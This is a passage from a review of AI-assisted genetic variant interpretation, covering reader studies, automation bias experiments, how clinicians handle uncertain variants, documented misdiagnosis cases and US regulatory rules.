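Preclassified variants need more care, because the software classifies them without a patient to compare them with. Nearly 49,000 of them would be classified as benign or likely benign before anyone had seen one in a sick child. If those classes went into ClinVar and a system like DiagAI learned from them, it would rank the variants low, as it did with the *COL4A4* variant. Each entry should be labeled as based only on an experiment and a prediction, so that a filter can keep the variant when it is new in the child or the gene fits the child's illness.

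## Do reviewers judge better with AI help, and do they catch its mistakes?

Having a curator approve software's proposals protects patients only if the curator notices when a proposal is wrong. Researchers measure this with reader studies, in which professionals, called readers, judge past cases with and without AI help. The researchers then compare the readers' answers with an expert panel's.

A study comparing reviewers' judgments with and without AI help should give each reviewer different cases in the two conditions, because a reviewer who sees the same case twice may remember it. Some cases are harder than others, so every case should appear in both conditions, judged by different reviewers. Reviewers also tire, or improve with practice, so the order of the conditions should vary.

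Overall accuracy can hide poor checking, even in a well-designed study. If the AI is right in 95 of 100 cases, reviewers who accept everything it proposes will score 95%. To find out whether reviewers catch mistakes, researchers have to look separately at the cases where the advice was wrong, and they often plant wrong advice to get enough such cases.

Few studies of any kind have looked at language models in variant classification. *A Systematic Review on the Generative AI Applications in Human Medical Genomics* (Changalidis, Barbitoff and colleagues, 2025) drew on 172 studies found up to January 2025, only nine of which dealt with clinical variant interpretation.

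### The ClinGeX study

Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026, *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent*) tested ClinGeX, an assistant that uses a language model to analyse genetic findings. The model has 105 "skills", each a set of instructions for one job, such as applying a guideline, searching ClinVar or running a predictor. ClinGeX picks the skills that fit a request, runs them and returns a report with its sources.

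The study had 45 readers, all professionals with roughly 3 to 10 years' experience, and 135 cases from patient records and published case reports. It covered three kinds of work, with 15 readers and 45 cases for each:

- In variant analysis, readers decided which of the 28 ACMG/AMP evidence codes applied to a variant and how strongly, and then chose one of the five classes.
- In rare disease, they decided whether a set of candidate variants explained a patient's illness.
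- In cancer, they recommended the next step for a patient after reading the tumour's molecular findings.

Each reader assessed three cases without AI help, three with the general chatbot DeepSeek and three with ClinGeX. Readers could search the web, databases and literature in all three conditions. There were 45 assessments per condition for each kind of work. The table shows how many matched the judgment of a panel of three experts, who did not know what help each reader had used.

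| Kind of work | Unaided | With DeepSeek | With ClinGeX | Median minutes per case, unaided and with ClinGeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variant analysis | 22.2% (10 of 45) | 15.6% (7) | 51.1% (23) | 60 and 15 |
| Rare disease | 28.9% (13) | 31.1% (14) | 57.8% (26) | 30 and 15 |
| Cancer decisions | 31.1% (14) | 20.0% (9) | 64.4% (29) | 15 and 11 |

The unaided scores are low partly because agreement was defined strictly. To count as agreeing in variant analysis, a reader had to choose exactly the right class, find every code the panel had applied and come within one grade of the panel's strength for each. The 22.2% therefore can't be compared with agreement rates between laboratories, which are usually based only on the class.

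With ClinGeX, readers chose the right class in 29 of 45 assessments. This was significantly better than with DeepSeek, by about 23 percentage points, but Zheng and colleagues report no significant gain over unaided readers. ClinGeX helped most clearly with the evidence. Readers using it found about 29 points more of the evidence codes that the panel had applied than they did unaided. The share of their codes that the panel considered unsupported was 10 points lower than in unaided work and 15 points lower than with DeepSeek.

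DeepSeek's scores were lower than the unaided scores on two of the three kinds of task. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign of the model's tendency to make things up. But the gaps were only three and five cases out of 45, so chance could explain them.

The time savings are less certain than the accuracy results. Readers estimated their average times after finishing the study, because they could spread each case over several sittings. Poor recall or a liking for the tool could have affected their estimates. The time saving in cancer work was not statistically significant.

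Confidence was a slightly better guide to accuracy with ClinGeX than without it. In variant analysis, Zheng and colleagues counted readers as fully certain if they made a definite call on all 28 codes. With ClinGeX, fully certain readers chose the right class in 8 of 9 assessments, and the others in 21 of 36. Fully certain readers were right in 3 of 7 assessments unaided and 7 of 10 with DeepSeek.

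In the other two kinds of work, readers rated their own confidence. Zheng and colleagues scored these ratings with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, where 0 is perfect. ClinGeX had the best score of the three conditions in both, 0.161 for cancer and 0.246 for rare disease. The rare disease score is still poor, since a reader who always claimed 50% confidence would score 0.25.

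The study did not test ClinGeX alone on the 135 cases, and its results do not separate cases where ClinGeX was right from those where it was wrong. The results therefore do not show whether readers corrected its mistakes, adopted them or overruled it when it was right. On a different set of 79 ClinVar variants, ClinGeX alone chose the reference class for 71.

Trials in general medicine suggest that a doctor's review does not always improve on the AI's answer. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors scored 76% with a language model and 74% without. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI help improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors with AI did not clearly beat the AI alone.

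The study's independence is also a concern because the variant cases, the readers and the expert panel came through Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai, whose geneticists helped develop ClinGeX. A repeat at hospitals that had no part in building the tool would be more convincing.

### A month of routine use

Zheng and colleagues also ran a one-month trial with 11 more experienced professionals from five medical centres. Each was responsible for reporting more than 500 cases a year, and none had taken part in the reader study. They used ClinGeX on tasks they chose and sent in feedback on 96 of them. The trial's rules barred ClinGeX's output from affecting any clinical report or any patient's care.

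The professionals fully adopted ClinGeX's conclusion in 70 tasks, partly adopted it in 21 and rejected it in five, so they adopted it at least partly in 94.8% of tasks. They reported saving more than 15 minutes on 17 of the 22 difficult tasks. The feedback covered most of their use of the system, since they held 111 conversations with it during the month.

A high adoption rate does not show that the professionals checked the conclusions well. If ClinGeX was wrong 5% of the time and the professionals caught every mistake, they would adopt 95% of its conclusions. If it was wrong 20% of the time and they caught a quarter of the mistakes, they would also adopt 95%. No expert panel reviewed the 96 conclusions, so nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

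The professionals seem not to have accepted everything ClinGeX proposed. In 37 tasks that involved evidence codes, they kept on average 80% to 87% of the proposed codes, depending on difficulty. But this doesn't show whether the codes they dropped were the wrong ones.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error it causes. In a commission error, a professional follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an omission error, the professional fails to act because the software gave no prompt. A curator makes a commission error by accepting an evidence code that the cited paper doesn't support, and an omission error by overlooking a variant that a triage tool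 ranked low.

No published study appears to have given variant curators deliberately wrong AI advice. The closest work in genetics, *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, asked medical geneticists to recognise genetic conditions from photographs of faces. Eighteen saw AI predictions and 13 saw explanations of the predictions. The study examined how the accuracy of the predictions affected the geneticists' performance, but recognising a condition from a face is a different skill from weighing the evidence on a variant.

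Researchers in other diagnostic fields have planted errors in suggestions presented as AI output. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product, which did not exist. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

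| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. A senior laboratory geneticist's sign-off may therefore offer less protection than it seems to.

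Training in AI doesn't remove the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial led by Ihsan Qazi, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Consulting ChatGPT's recommendations was optional, and about 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half the doctors received error-free recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

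The doctors who received the errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the others scored 84.9%. The difference was 14 points after adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, they scored about 28 points lower on those. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice.

The researchers chose how often the AI was wrong in these experiments, so the results show how people respond to wrong advice, not how often a real tool would mislead them. When the AI is seldom wrong, the benefits can be much larger than the harm. In a trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. Pathologists corrected 477 diagnoses with its help and were less accurate with it in 32 readings. In 12 of those 32, they had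 followed the AI's wrong advice.

The balance was different in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 assessments, following the AI's advice moved their estimate across a 25% threshold. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and created one in 38. The study reports the 38 new mistakes as an automation bias rate of about 7%. That figure understates how likely pathologists are to follow wrong advice when they receive it, because the 560 include all the assessments where the AI was right. Under time pressure, pathologists did not follow wrong advice more often, but when they did, their estimates were further off.

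The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify, so variant work may be especially prone to automation bias. A radiologist can recheck a mammogram in seconds, but a curator verifying one evidence code may have to find a paper, read its methods and work out which patient carried which variant. The expert panel in the ClinGeX study applied about four codes per variant, so a reader who spent 15 minutes on a case had under four minutes per code, including the wait for ClinGeX's answer.

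### Mistakes to look for in variant work

Crediting evidence to the wrong variant is one of the easiest mistakes to miss. One task in the one-month trial concerned p.Arg611Cys, a variant in the gene *LRP6* that replaces arginine with cysteine at position 611 of the protein. A ClinVar submission cited a family as evidence for this variant, but the family carried a different one, p.Tyr418His. The cited paper also reported laboratory data on p.Arg611Cys, so a curator who searched the paper for that name would have found a match and might have looked no further.

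In this case ClinGeX found the mismatch, and the mistake was in a database that curators rely on. A language model that repeated the submission's claim would have passed on the mistake with a real citation. The curator has to confirm that the family in the paper carried the variant under review, not just that the paper exists and mentions it.

A draft can also wrongly assume that a variant is inherited. Another task concerned a *TP53* variant in the blood of an older man with metastatic prostate cancer. It appeared in only 8–18% of the DNA, whereas an inherited variant on one copy of a gene should appear in about half. The variant could have come from a group of altered blood cells, the tumour, or a change early in the man's development that affected only some of his cells. Reporting it as inherited could have worried his children needlessly. ClinGeX recommended testing another tissue first.

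Language models can also give evidence too much weight. For a variant in the gene *PIK3CD*, two laboratory studies were evidence of harm and a computer prediction was evidence against it. The reference classification was "likely pathogenic". ClinGeX agreed, but OpenAI's Deep Research and the biomedical agent Biomni both classified the variant as "pathogenic". Zheng and colleagues chose this example to show ClinGeX at its best, so it does not indicate how common the mistake is. A reviewer can often catch this mistake by adding up the evidence points again.

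Some mistakes begin in the input file. In *DISCERN*, Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues (2026) tested eight AI models on 203 life-science tasks, including some built from ClinVar records and a patient's variant file. They planted problems such as population frequencies on the wrong scale, positions from a different version of the reference genome, and contaminated samples. If a file gives frequencies as percentages and the software expects fractions, a variant that 0.5% of people carry will look as if half the population carries it. The software could then discard the variant as too common to cause a rare disease.

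The models often identified a problem but did not fully account for it. Across all the fields that Huang and colleagues tested, models earned full credit for recognising a planted problem in 425 analyses, but in 126 of these (30%) their conclusions only partly reflected it. A warning in the middle of an AI report may therefore not be reflected in the final classification, so the reviewer has to check.

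False alarms were even more common. Each model also received eight files with nothing wrong, and together the models accepted only 19 of these 64. GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest overall score, accepted one of its eight. A curator who sees that many false warnings may stop reading them and miss a real one.

### Interface measures against over-reliance

There is weak evidence that reviewers judge better when the software explains its answer. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students analysed chest X-rays with three kinds of AI explanation and with none. When the AI was wrong, a correct explanation misled them into agreeing with it. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, found that more explanation did not always improve the trust or accuracy of 28 clinicians working on breast cancer. In an experiment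 by Jabbour and colleagues, also summarised in *AI Consilium*, biased AI advice reduced clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not prevent this.

The same could easily happen with variants. A draft might correctly explain that a variant has a very high REVEL score at a position that has hardly changed during evolution, and then wrongly conclude that it is likely pathogenic. A top score alone is not enough for that classification.

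Links to sources have a stronger record but a serious drawback. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors each answered 16 dermatology questions. They then saw the answer of an AI assistant called CORA with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

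Sources that seemed to support CORA's answer helped doctors when CORA was right and misled them when it was wrong. When a doctor had been wrong and CORA was right, the doctor switched to CORA's answer in 77% of cases if a source seemed to support it and in 34% if none did. When the doctor had been right and CORA was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in only 8 of 23 cases if a source seemed to support CORA, but in 23 of 25 if none did. The last two groups are small, and questions with misleading sources may also have been harder. Still, a curator would face the same situation with the *LRP6* paper, where a real source appears to support a wrong claim.

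Another proposal is for people to record their own answer before they see the AI's. A newsletter from the US National Society of Genetic Counselors (NSGC) reports that Keren and colleagues recommend this "commit-then-compare" approach for medical trainees. The doctors in Chanda's study worked this way, and 15 of 23 still gave up a correct answer when a source seemed to support CORA's wrong one. Committing first is therefore not enough, but it does show which answers changed after the AI's advice, so a laboratory could send those cases to the second reviewer.

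Showing reviewers how reliable each AI answer is has the best experimental support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 72 doctors. As in the earlier trial, three of the six AI recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light, based on the average of three language models from different families. The second group scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

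A traffic-light rating based on agreement between models might work less well for variants, because models trained on the same databases can share the same mistakes, as missense predictors do. If three models had all learned the same wrong ClinVar entry, they would agree and the light would be green. A rating that showed whether different kinds of evidence agree, such as a prediction and an experiment, would probably be more useful to a curator.

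General warnings have little effect while people are using the AI. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which people sorted images of dark and light cells with help from a simulated AI that was wrong about one type of image. On those images, the error rate was 32% for people who had been warned, 35% for people who had not, and 4% for people without AI. The warning helped more in a later phase that tested whether the bias persisted, when the error rate was 15% with a warning, 24% without one, and 6% for people who had worked without AI.

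Other measures have a clear rationale, but no one has tested whether they make reviewers more accurate. When a language model screened guidelines for use in ClinGeX, Zheng and colleagues had it write comments for the expert reviewers instead of giving scores, because they feared the experts would rely on a single number. *A Semantic Model of Genetic Evidence* (2026) proposes keeping annotations drafted by AI separate from those written by curators, and uses software to check that both follow the same format. Separate labels would let a later reviewer see which evidence no person had assessed. The format check could reject an entry with a missing field, but a correctly formatted entry that describes the wrong family would pass.

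In a reply to Qazi's first trial, summarised in the NSGC newsletter, Zwaan and colleagues argue against treating all AI advice with the same suspicion. They want the level of checking to depend on how accurate people and the AI each are at a task, and on whether the two make different mistakes. For variant work, this would mean that reviewers do little checking of population frequencies looked up automatically, once a laboratory has confirmed that the lookup works, but closely read any claim about a family or an experiment.

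Reviewers also need to keep the skills that let them recognize when the AI is wrong. NSGC's *AI/ML in Genomics and Genetic Counseling Issue 6* reports that gastroenterologists in Poland found abnormalities in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they began using an AI system, but in only 22.4% after it was switched off. Reader studies lasting a few weeks cannot detect a loss like this. A laboratory could guard against it by having curators classify some variants without AI every month.

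A laboratory can also measure how well its curators catch mistakes. It could take cases it has already reported, change one piece of evidence in the AI's draft, such as the variant a family carried, and mix the altered drafts into curators' normal work. No patient would be at risk, because the real reports have already gone out. If curators corrected 24 of 30 altered drafts, the estimated catch rate would be 80%, with a 95% interval of about 61% to 92%.

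## What should a clinician do with an uncertain or predicted result?

A variant of uncertain significance (VUS) is a reason for a doctor to re-examine the patient, ask about relatives and order the test that might resolve the uncertainty. The doctor is the one who can do this once the laboratory has signed its report. A VUS alone doesn't justify an operation, or testing healthy relatives to find out who is at risk. A high predictor score doesn't change this, since under the current rules a variant with even a top score remains uncertain without other evidence.

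### Does the result fit the patient?

The doctor first compares the patient with the disease that the gene causes, including the age when symptoms began and how the illness runs in the family. Baby Badger Network ECHO's *Case Recommendation Summary* (2025), from a teaching session for clinicians, describes a toddler with seizures who had a variant of uncertain significance in each of ten genes. Family testing found nine of the variants in unaffected relatives. The tenth, in the sodium channel gene *SCN1A*, was not inherited from either parent. Harmful *SCN1A* variants often arise this way, and one altered copy is enough to cause illness, so this variant became the leading candidate for the cause.

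Finding the other nine variants in a healthy parent doesn't quite show that they are harmless. A healthy parent can carry a harmful variant if the disease is recessive or the variant has low penetrance, so the doctor would check how each gene's disease is inherited before dismissing its variant.

The toddler also had a sibling with similar seizures, which counts against the *SCN1A* explanation because a variant that arose in one child should be absent from the other. Testing the sibling for the variant would help the doctor more than another computer score. If the sibling lacks it, something else may be causing the seizures in both children. If the sibling has it, one parent probably carries it in some egg or sperm cells, which a blood test can miss.

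The doctor needs to know which evidence the laboratory has already counted. If a curator gave the variant points because the patient's features match the disease linked to the gene, a doctor who treats that match as further support for the result is counting it twice.

### Which test would settle it?

*Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance* (Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues, 2026), a statement from the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG), lists the main ways to gather more evidence. The table matches these methods to the questions they answer.

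| Question | Test | Result that points towards harm |
|---|---|---|
| Is the variant new in the patient? | Sequence both parents | Neither parent has it |
| Are two variants in a recessive gene on different copies? | Sequence both parents | One came from each parent |
| Does the variant travel with the disease? | Test affected and unaffected relatives | Affected relatives have it and unaffected ones do not |
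| Does it disrupt splicing? | Analyse the patient's RNA | The RNA has a missing or extra piece |
| Does the protein still work? | Measure enzyme activity, examine tissue or run a functional assay | Activity is low or the protein is missing |
| Does the patient's DNA show the disorder's chemical pattern? | Analyse methylation, the chemical marks on DNA | The pattern matches the disorder |

The best test is one that could change the variant's classification. Suppose a variant has 4 points from its REVEL score and needs 2 more to become likely pathogenic. An affected sibling would share a harmless inherited variant half the time by chance, so finding the variant in a sibling at best doubles the odds that it is harmful, which adds about 1 point. An affected first cousin would share it by chance only one time in eight, so finding it in a cousin can add nearly 3 points. Both figures assume that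 the disease is dominant and that the relative is ill for the same reason as the patient, so the doctor should confirm the relative's diagnosis first.

A prediction can help a clinician choose a confirmatory test. For example, RNA analysis directly tests a predicted splicing fault, provided the gene is active in the tissue sampled. A second predictor draws on much of the same information as the first, so it does not count as a confirmatory test.

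The evidence needed to classify an uncertain variant often has to come from the patient's family. Of the more than 4 million variants in ClinVar, 78% were each submitted by only one laboratory. Mighton and colleagues think that most of these have been found in only one person, so it may take years for another patient with the same variant to appear. They encourage laboratories to name the useful follow-up test on the report, and ask doctors to send the results back. If the report has no such advice, a doctor can ask the laboratory what finding would move the variant out of the uncertain class.

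### When a VUS belongs on a report

Until this year, laboratories had little general guidance on when to tell a patient about a VUS. The ACMG's statement, announced on 1 July (ACMG, 2026), recommends reporting one when the patient has symptoms and the gene relates to them. It advises against reporting one in a person with no symptoms or relevant family history, for instance in population screening, newborn sequencing or carrier screening of one person. A VUS in a healthy person is no more likely to be harmful than any other VUS in the population.

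Even for a patient with symptoms, a laboratory may leave out a single VUS in a recessive gene, or move it to a supplement, unless the gene matches the illness very well. In exome and genome sequencing, the ACMG wants laboratories to omit or play down variants in genes that are a poor match for the patient's features. But a laboratory that doesn't know those features has to report more, so a doctor who writes only "seizures" on the request form is likely to get a longer and less useful list of variants.

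The statement allows a few exceptions for healthy people, with counselling and consent. For example, a laboratory could report a VUS with strong evidence when a couple is planning a pregnancy and the partner has a pathogenic variant in the same gene.

Leaving a VUS out of a report also has risks. GRSM, a law firm that defended a genetic testing company, describes a family's suit for more than $150 million over a variant in the gene *ABCD1*. The company had classified the mother's variant as a VUS before her child was born and did not report it. The firm says it won a significant victory shortly before trial. The exception for couples would not have helped this family, because *ABCD1* is on the X chromosome and a son can fall ill from his mother's variant alone.

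The ACMG's working group surveyed 828 people in 43 countries before settling its advice. About 48% were doctors or genetic counsellors and 42% worked in genetic laboratories. Every proposal had majority support except one, which 46% supported. It advised against reporting a VUS from a chromosome test done after birth if the variant was unrelated to the patient's symptoms or family history.

Patients and their representatives generally wanted laboratories to report variants of uncertain significance (VUS) in more situations than professionals did. But only 36 patients and representatives answered the survey, mostly through advocacy groups, and 62% of all respondents were in the United States. The survey is therefore better evidence of what American professionals will accept than of what patients want.

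About 33% of reports from multigene panels now include a VUS, and 75% to 95% of the VUS that laboratories reclassify move towards benign. The second figure covers only reclassified VUS, and most VUS have not changed class. *Reclassification Is All You Missed* (Ravi, Nie and colleagues, 2026) cites a large hereditary cancer cohort in which 24.9% of reported VUS later changed class. If the same split applied there, about 75 of every 100 VUS would stay uncertain, 19 to 24 would move towards benign and one to six towards pathogenic. The estimate is crude because it combines different groups of patients, but it shows why a doctor should neither act on a VUS as if it were a diagnosis nor dismiss it as harmless.

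### VUS-low, VUS-mid and VUS-high

A VUS can have a 10% to 90% chance of being harmful, so the ACMG now strongly recommends that laboratories print a subclass on the report. The standard terms will come from the draft SVC v4.0 rules and range from VUS-low, with the least evidence of harm, to VUS-high. More than 60% of the survey's respondents supported reporting the subclass.

A doctor can use the subclass to decide which variants to follow up first. Following up every VUS is slow for clinics and laboratories, and Mighton and colleagues suggest starting with VUS-high. This could also help patients from less-studied ancestry groups, who receive more VUS results. Many of those results would be VUS-low, and a doctor could safely give them less attention.

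A variant can be classed as VUS-high on a predictor score alone, since a REVEL score of 0.95 is enough to give it 4 points. Another variant might get the same 4 points from a confirmed new mutation in an affected child. Both are labeled VUS-high, but the first classification uses no evidence from patients or families. A doctor can find out which evidence was used only by asking for the evidence codes.

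A falsely low prediction can also cause harm. The ACMG suggests that laboratories consider leaving VUS-low variants off some reports, mainly where testing seldom finds the cause, as in most inherited cancer testing. If a falsely low score takes 2 points from a variant that had 2, the variant becomes VUS-low and the laboratory may not report it. The doctor then has no reason to order the family tests that could have corrected the error.

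### Harm from misread results

In the best-documented family case, a misread variant led doctors to diagnose more than 20 people with a heart condition they did not have. The case began with the sudden death of a 13-year-old boy, according to Mayo Clinic's *Sudden cardiac death of teen reminds physicians of promises, challenges*. The Scientist's *Genotyping “Surrogates” Misdiagnoses Deadly Heart Condition* reports that doctors first tested his brother instead of him and found a variant in *KCNQ1*, a gene linked to long QT syndrome. They diagnosed the syndrome in the brother and in relatives on the father's side who had the same variant. The brother's implanted defibrillator later shocked him twice when he didn't need it.

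None of the relatives who went to Mayo for a second opinion had symptoms of long QT syndrome, and their heart tracings were normal at rest and on a treadmill. Michael Ackerman's team then sequenced the dead boy's DNA and found that he had died of a heart muscle disease caused by a different variant, which no one else in the family had. Examining the relatives and testing the right person would have avoided the chain of errors. At Ackerman's clinic, 40% of patients who arrived with a diagnosis of long QT syndrome left without it.

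*Genetic Misdiagnoses and the Potential for Health Disparities* (Manrai, Funke and colleagues, 2016) examined five variants that earlier papers had mistakenly linked to hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle. All five were far more common in Black Americans than in white Americans, and about 27% of Black Americans carried the most common one. The disease affects about 1 person in 500, so even if every Black patient with the disease had that variant, fewer than 1% of its carriers would be ill.

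Two of the five variants had appeared in patients' reports. Between 2005 and 2007, seven people tested at one Boston laboratory were told they had a pathogenic or presumed pathogenic variant that the laboratory later reclassified as benign. Five of the seven were of African ancestry, and the ancestry of the other two was not recorded. The two original studies had compared patients with only 85 and 100 healthy people, and neither explicitly included people of African ancestry. In a simulation, a comparison group of 200 people, only 10% of them Black, had a 50% chance of showing that the less common of the two variants was harmless.

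The study counted wrong reports but did not track the treatment that followed. After a wrong report, relatives with the harmless variant may have years of heart checks and give up sport, while relatives without it may stop having checks they need.

The third case, described in *Belser v. Quest Diagnostics, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the District of South Carolina, 2020), ended in a child's death and a lawsuit. The boy's seizures began when he was about four months old. In 2006 his neurologist suspected Dravet syndrome, a severe epilepsy often caused by *SCN1A* variants. Two drugs had failed and the diagnosis was unsettled, so the neurologist added carbamazepine, a sodium channel blocker that doctors normally avoid in Dravet syndrome.

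A geneticist in another city ordered an *SCN1A* test, and in June 2007 the laboratory, Athena Diagnostics, reported a VUS to the geneticist. The court found no evidence that the report reached the neurologist, who kept raising the dose. The boy died after a seizure in January 2008.

His mother, Amy Williams, argued that Athena should have called the variant pathogenic in 2007, because papers linking it to Dravet syndrome already existed, one of them co-written by Athena staff. Athena replied that there was only one earlier patient, and that nobody had confirmed that patient's paternity, so the variant might have been inherited. Athena changed the variant to "pathogenic" on its own list in April 2009. In 2020 the court ruled for Athena, concluding that no reasonable jury could find the original classification wrong.

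In *What A Mess* (The DNA Exchange, 2020), the genetic counsellor Robert Resta accepts that most specialists think the VUS label was right for 2007. He sees the case mainly as a failure of communication, and argues that the laboratory should have explained its reasoning in the report and could have phoned the doctor. This seems the right lesson. The court noted that even if the neurologist had asked for a review, Athena would not have reclassified the variant until after the boy's death. But a neurologist who already suspected Dravet syndrome did not need to wait for a new classification. A VUS in the gene that fits the illness would have been a reason to test the parents and to reconsider a drug that is dangerous for people with Dravet syndrome.

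### Did a predictor cause any of this?

None of these accounts attributes the problem to a machine-learning predictor. The Boston laboratory relied on published studies with poor comparison groups, and the dispute over *SCN1A* was about case reports and paternity. In the case of the long QT family, the Mayo researchers warned of serious problems in the databases that laboratories use to interpret variants, according to *Genetic testing fumbles, revealing 'dark side' of precision medicine* (Begley, 2016). The Federal Judicial Center's *Algorithms Based on Genetic Data*, a guide for US judges, uses the *SCN1A* case to introduce algorithms that predict variant effects, which could mislead readers into thinking that one was involved.

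There appears to be no published case of a patient's injury being traced to a predictor's score, but this is only mildly reassuring. The tests in Boston and South Carolina date from 2005 to 2008, before REVEL existed, and laboratories have been able to assign 4 points to a score only since 2022. A falsely low score is hard to detect because the family gets a report with no diagnosis. If a laboratory doesn't record the score and its version, nobody can later establish whether the prediction caused the harm.

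The older cases still show how such harm would happen. A doctor who gave a defibrillator to someone with a normal heart tracing because their *KCNQ1* variant had a high prediction score would be repeating the long QT mistake, this time by trusting a prediction too much.

### Telling patients when the class changes

Williams learned of her son's result in September 2014, more than seven years after the report, when she was considering another pregnancy and a genetic counsellor requested a copy. Roberts and Foulkes write in *Genetic Duties* that US laboratories and doctors have no legal duty to tell patients about a reclassification, even one that could change their care. Practice varies widely. In a national survey cited by Ravi and colleagues, 40% of cancer genetic counsellors and 12.5% of oncologists said they often recontacted patients. Manrai and colleagues could not tell from the records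 whether anyone had recontacted the families in Boston.

The ACMG encourages laboratories to update reports and suggests an order for those that can't update them all. Variants that lose a pathogenic or benign classification come first, because patients and doctors don't expect those classes to change and may already have acted on them. VUS that become pathogenic or benign come second, and changes between "likely pathogenic" and "pathogenic", or "likely benign" and "benign", come last. The order makes sense overall, but a VUS that becomes pathogenic in a gene like *SCN1A* can affect which drug a child takes that week, so a laboratory would do well to move such cases up.

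Relying on patients to check whether a result has changed is a poor substitute for follow-up by the clinic. In the comments under Resta's article, Williams asked whether a mother already arranging specialists and therapy should also have phoned the laboratory, and whether calling monthly or yearly would have been enough. A more workable approach is for the clinic to give the family a copy of the report, schedule its own review, and check with the laboratory again before any decision that depends on the result, such as one about surgery, pregnancy or a new drug.

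### Patients who use AI on their own results

Finlayson and Rehm expect patients to reanalyse their own genomes with consumer AI more and more often, according to an NSGC newsletter's summary of their commentary. They cite a general-purpose AI that found new diagnoses in about 4.8% of unsolved cases, and want accredited laboratories to interpret what patients find.

The 4.8% appears to come from the study of 376 unsolved cases with OpenAI's model, and a patient using AI at home doesn't have that study's expert review or laboratory confirmation. A doctor can treat a patient's AI finding as a lead. The doctor can first get the exact name of the variant and have an accredited laboratory confirm that the patient has it, then check how well it fits the patient and family, as with any other result.

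Ravi and colleagues looked for patients who might have missed a reclassification. Their program, PRISM, used a small language model to screen 3.9 million public posts from 32 health communities on Reddit for people describing an old genetic result. It then looked up each person's variant in ClinVar and, if its classification seemed to have changed, drafted a message suggesting that the person see a genetic counsellor. The researchers sent none of the messages.

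PRISM flagged 11,253 posts but could match only 399 of them to a ClinVar classification. The old and current classes differed in 123 of these. Most of the differences (112) were moves to "conflicting", and only five were from uncertain to pathogenic or likely pathogenic. Many were not real changes, because PRISM had compared one laboratory's old submission with ClinVar's overall class today. When the researchers checked archived copies of ClinVar, only 45 of the 123 had changed or first appeared there after the person's test.

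A clinician then rated 30 of the drafts and found that 27 stated the reclassification correctly, but only 15 were fit to send. Common faults were inconsistent advice on whom to see, needless repetition, and guesses about what a doctor might do. Of the three drafts about a variant moving from uncertain to pathogenic or likely pathogenic, only one was fit to send, and the other two did not name the gene.

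The count of 27 correct drafts is generous because the clinician checked them against PRISM's own lookup, so a draft could count as correct and still tell someone about a change that never happened. The exact rates are uncertain with one clinician and 30 drafts, but a person should read every draft because a wrong message could frighten someone and holding one back does no harm. An AI judge could not replace that person, because its ratings matched the clinician's no better than chance.

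Ravi and colleagues also tested whether two AI agents that can search the web could find a variant's current ClinVar class, which suggests what happens when a patient asks a chatbot whether a variant has been reclassified. Claude Code found the correct class for 69 of 84 variants. Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, found it for 53 of 74 and declined to answer for 17. PRISM's direct lookup was right for 83 of the 84 and 73 of the 74. ClinVar is free to search, so a doctor or patient with the variant's exact name can look it up there without asking a chatbot. If the class has changed, the next step is to ask the laboratory that issued the report to reassess the variant.

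## What do regulators and professional bodies require?

The main rules in the US, the EU and the UK determine which products need approval, who may run a test and who is responsible for the result. None of them specifies how often a reviewer must catch a wrong prediction. Which rules apply depends mostly on whether a company sells the software or a laboratory builds it into its own test.

### Software that a company sells in the US

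The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and US law counts much diagnostic software as a device. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that helps health professionals make decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency reads the exemption. The guidance isn't binding, but its four tests come from the statute, and software is exempt only if it passes all of them:

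1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
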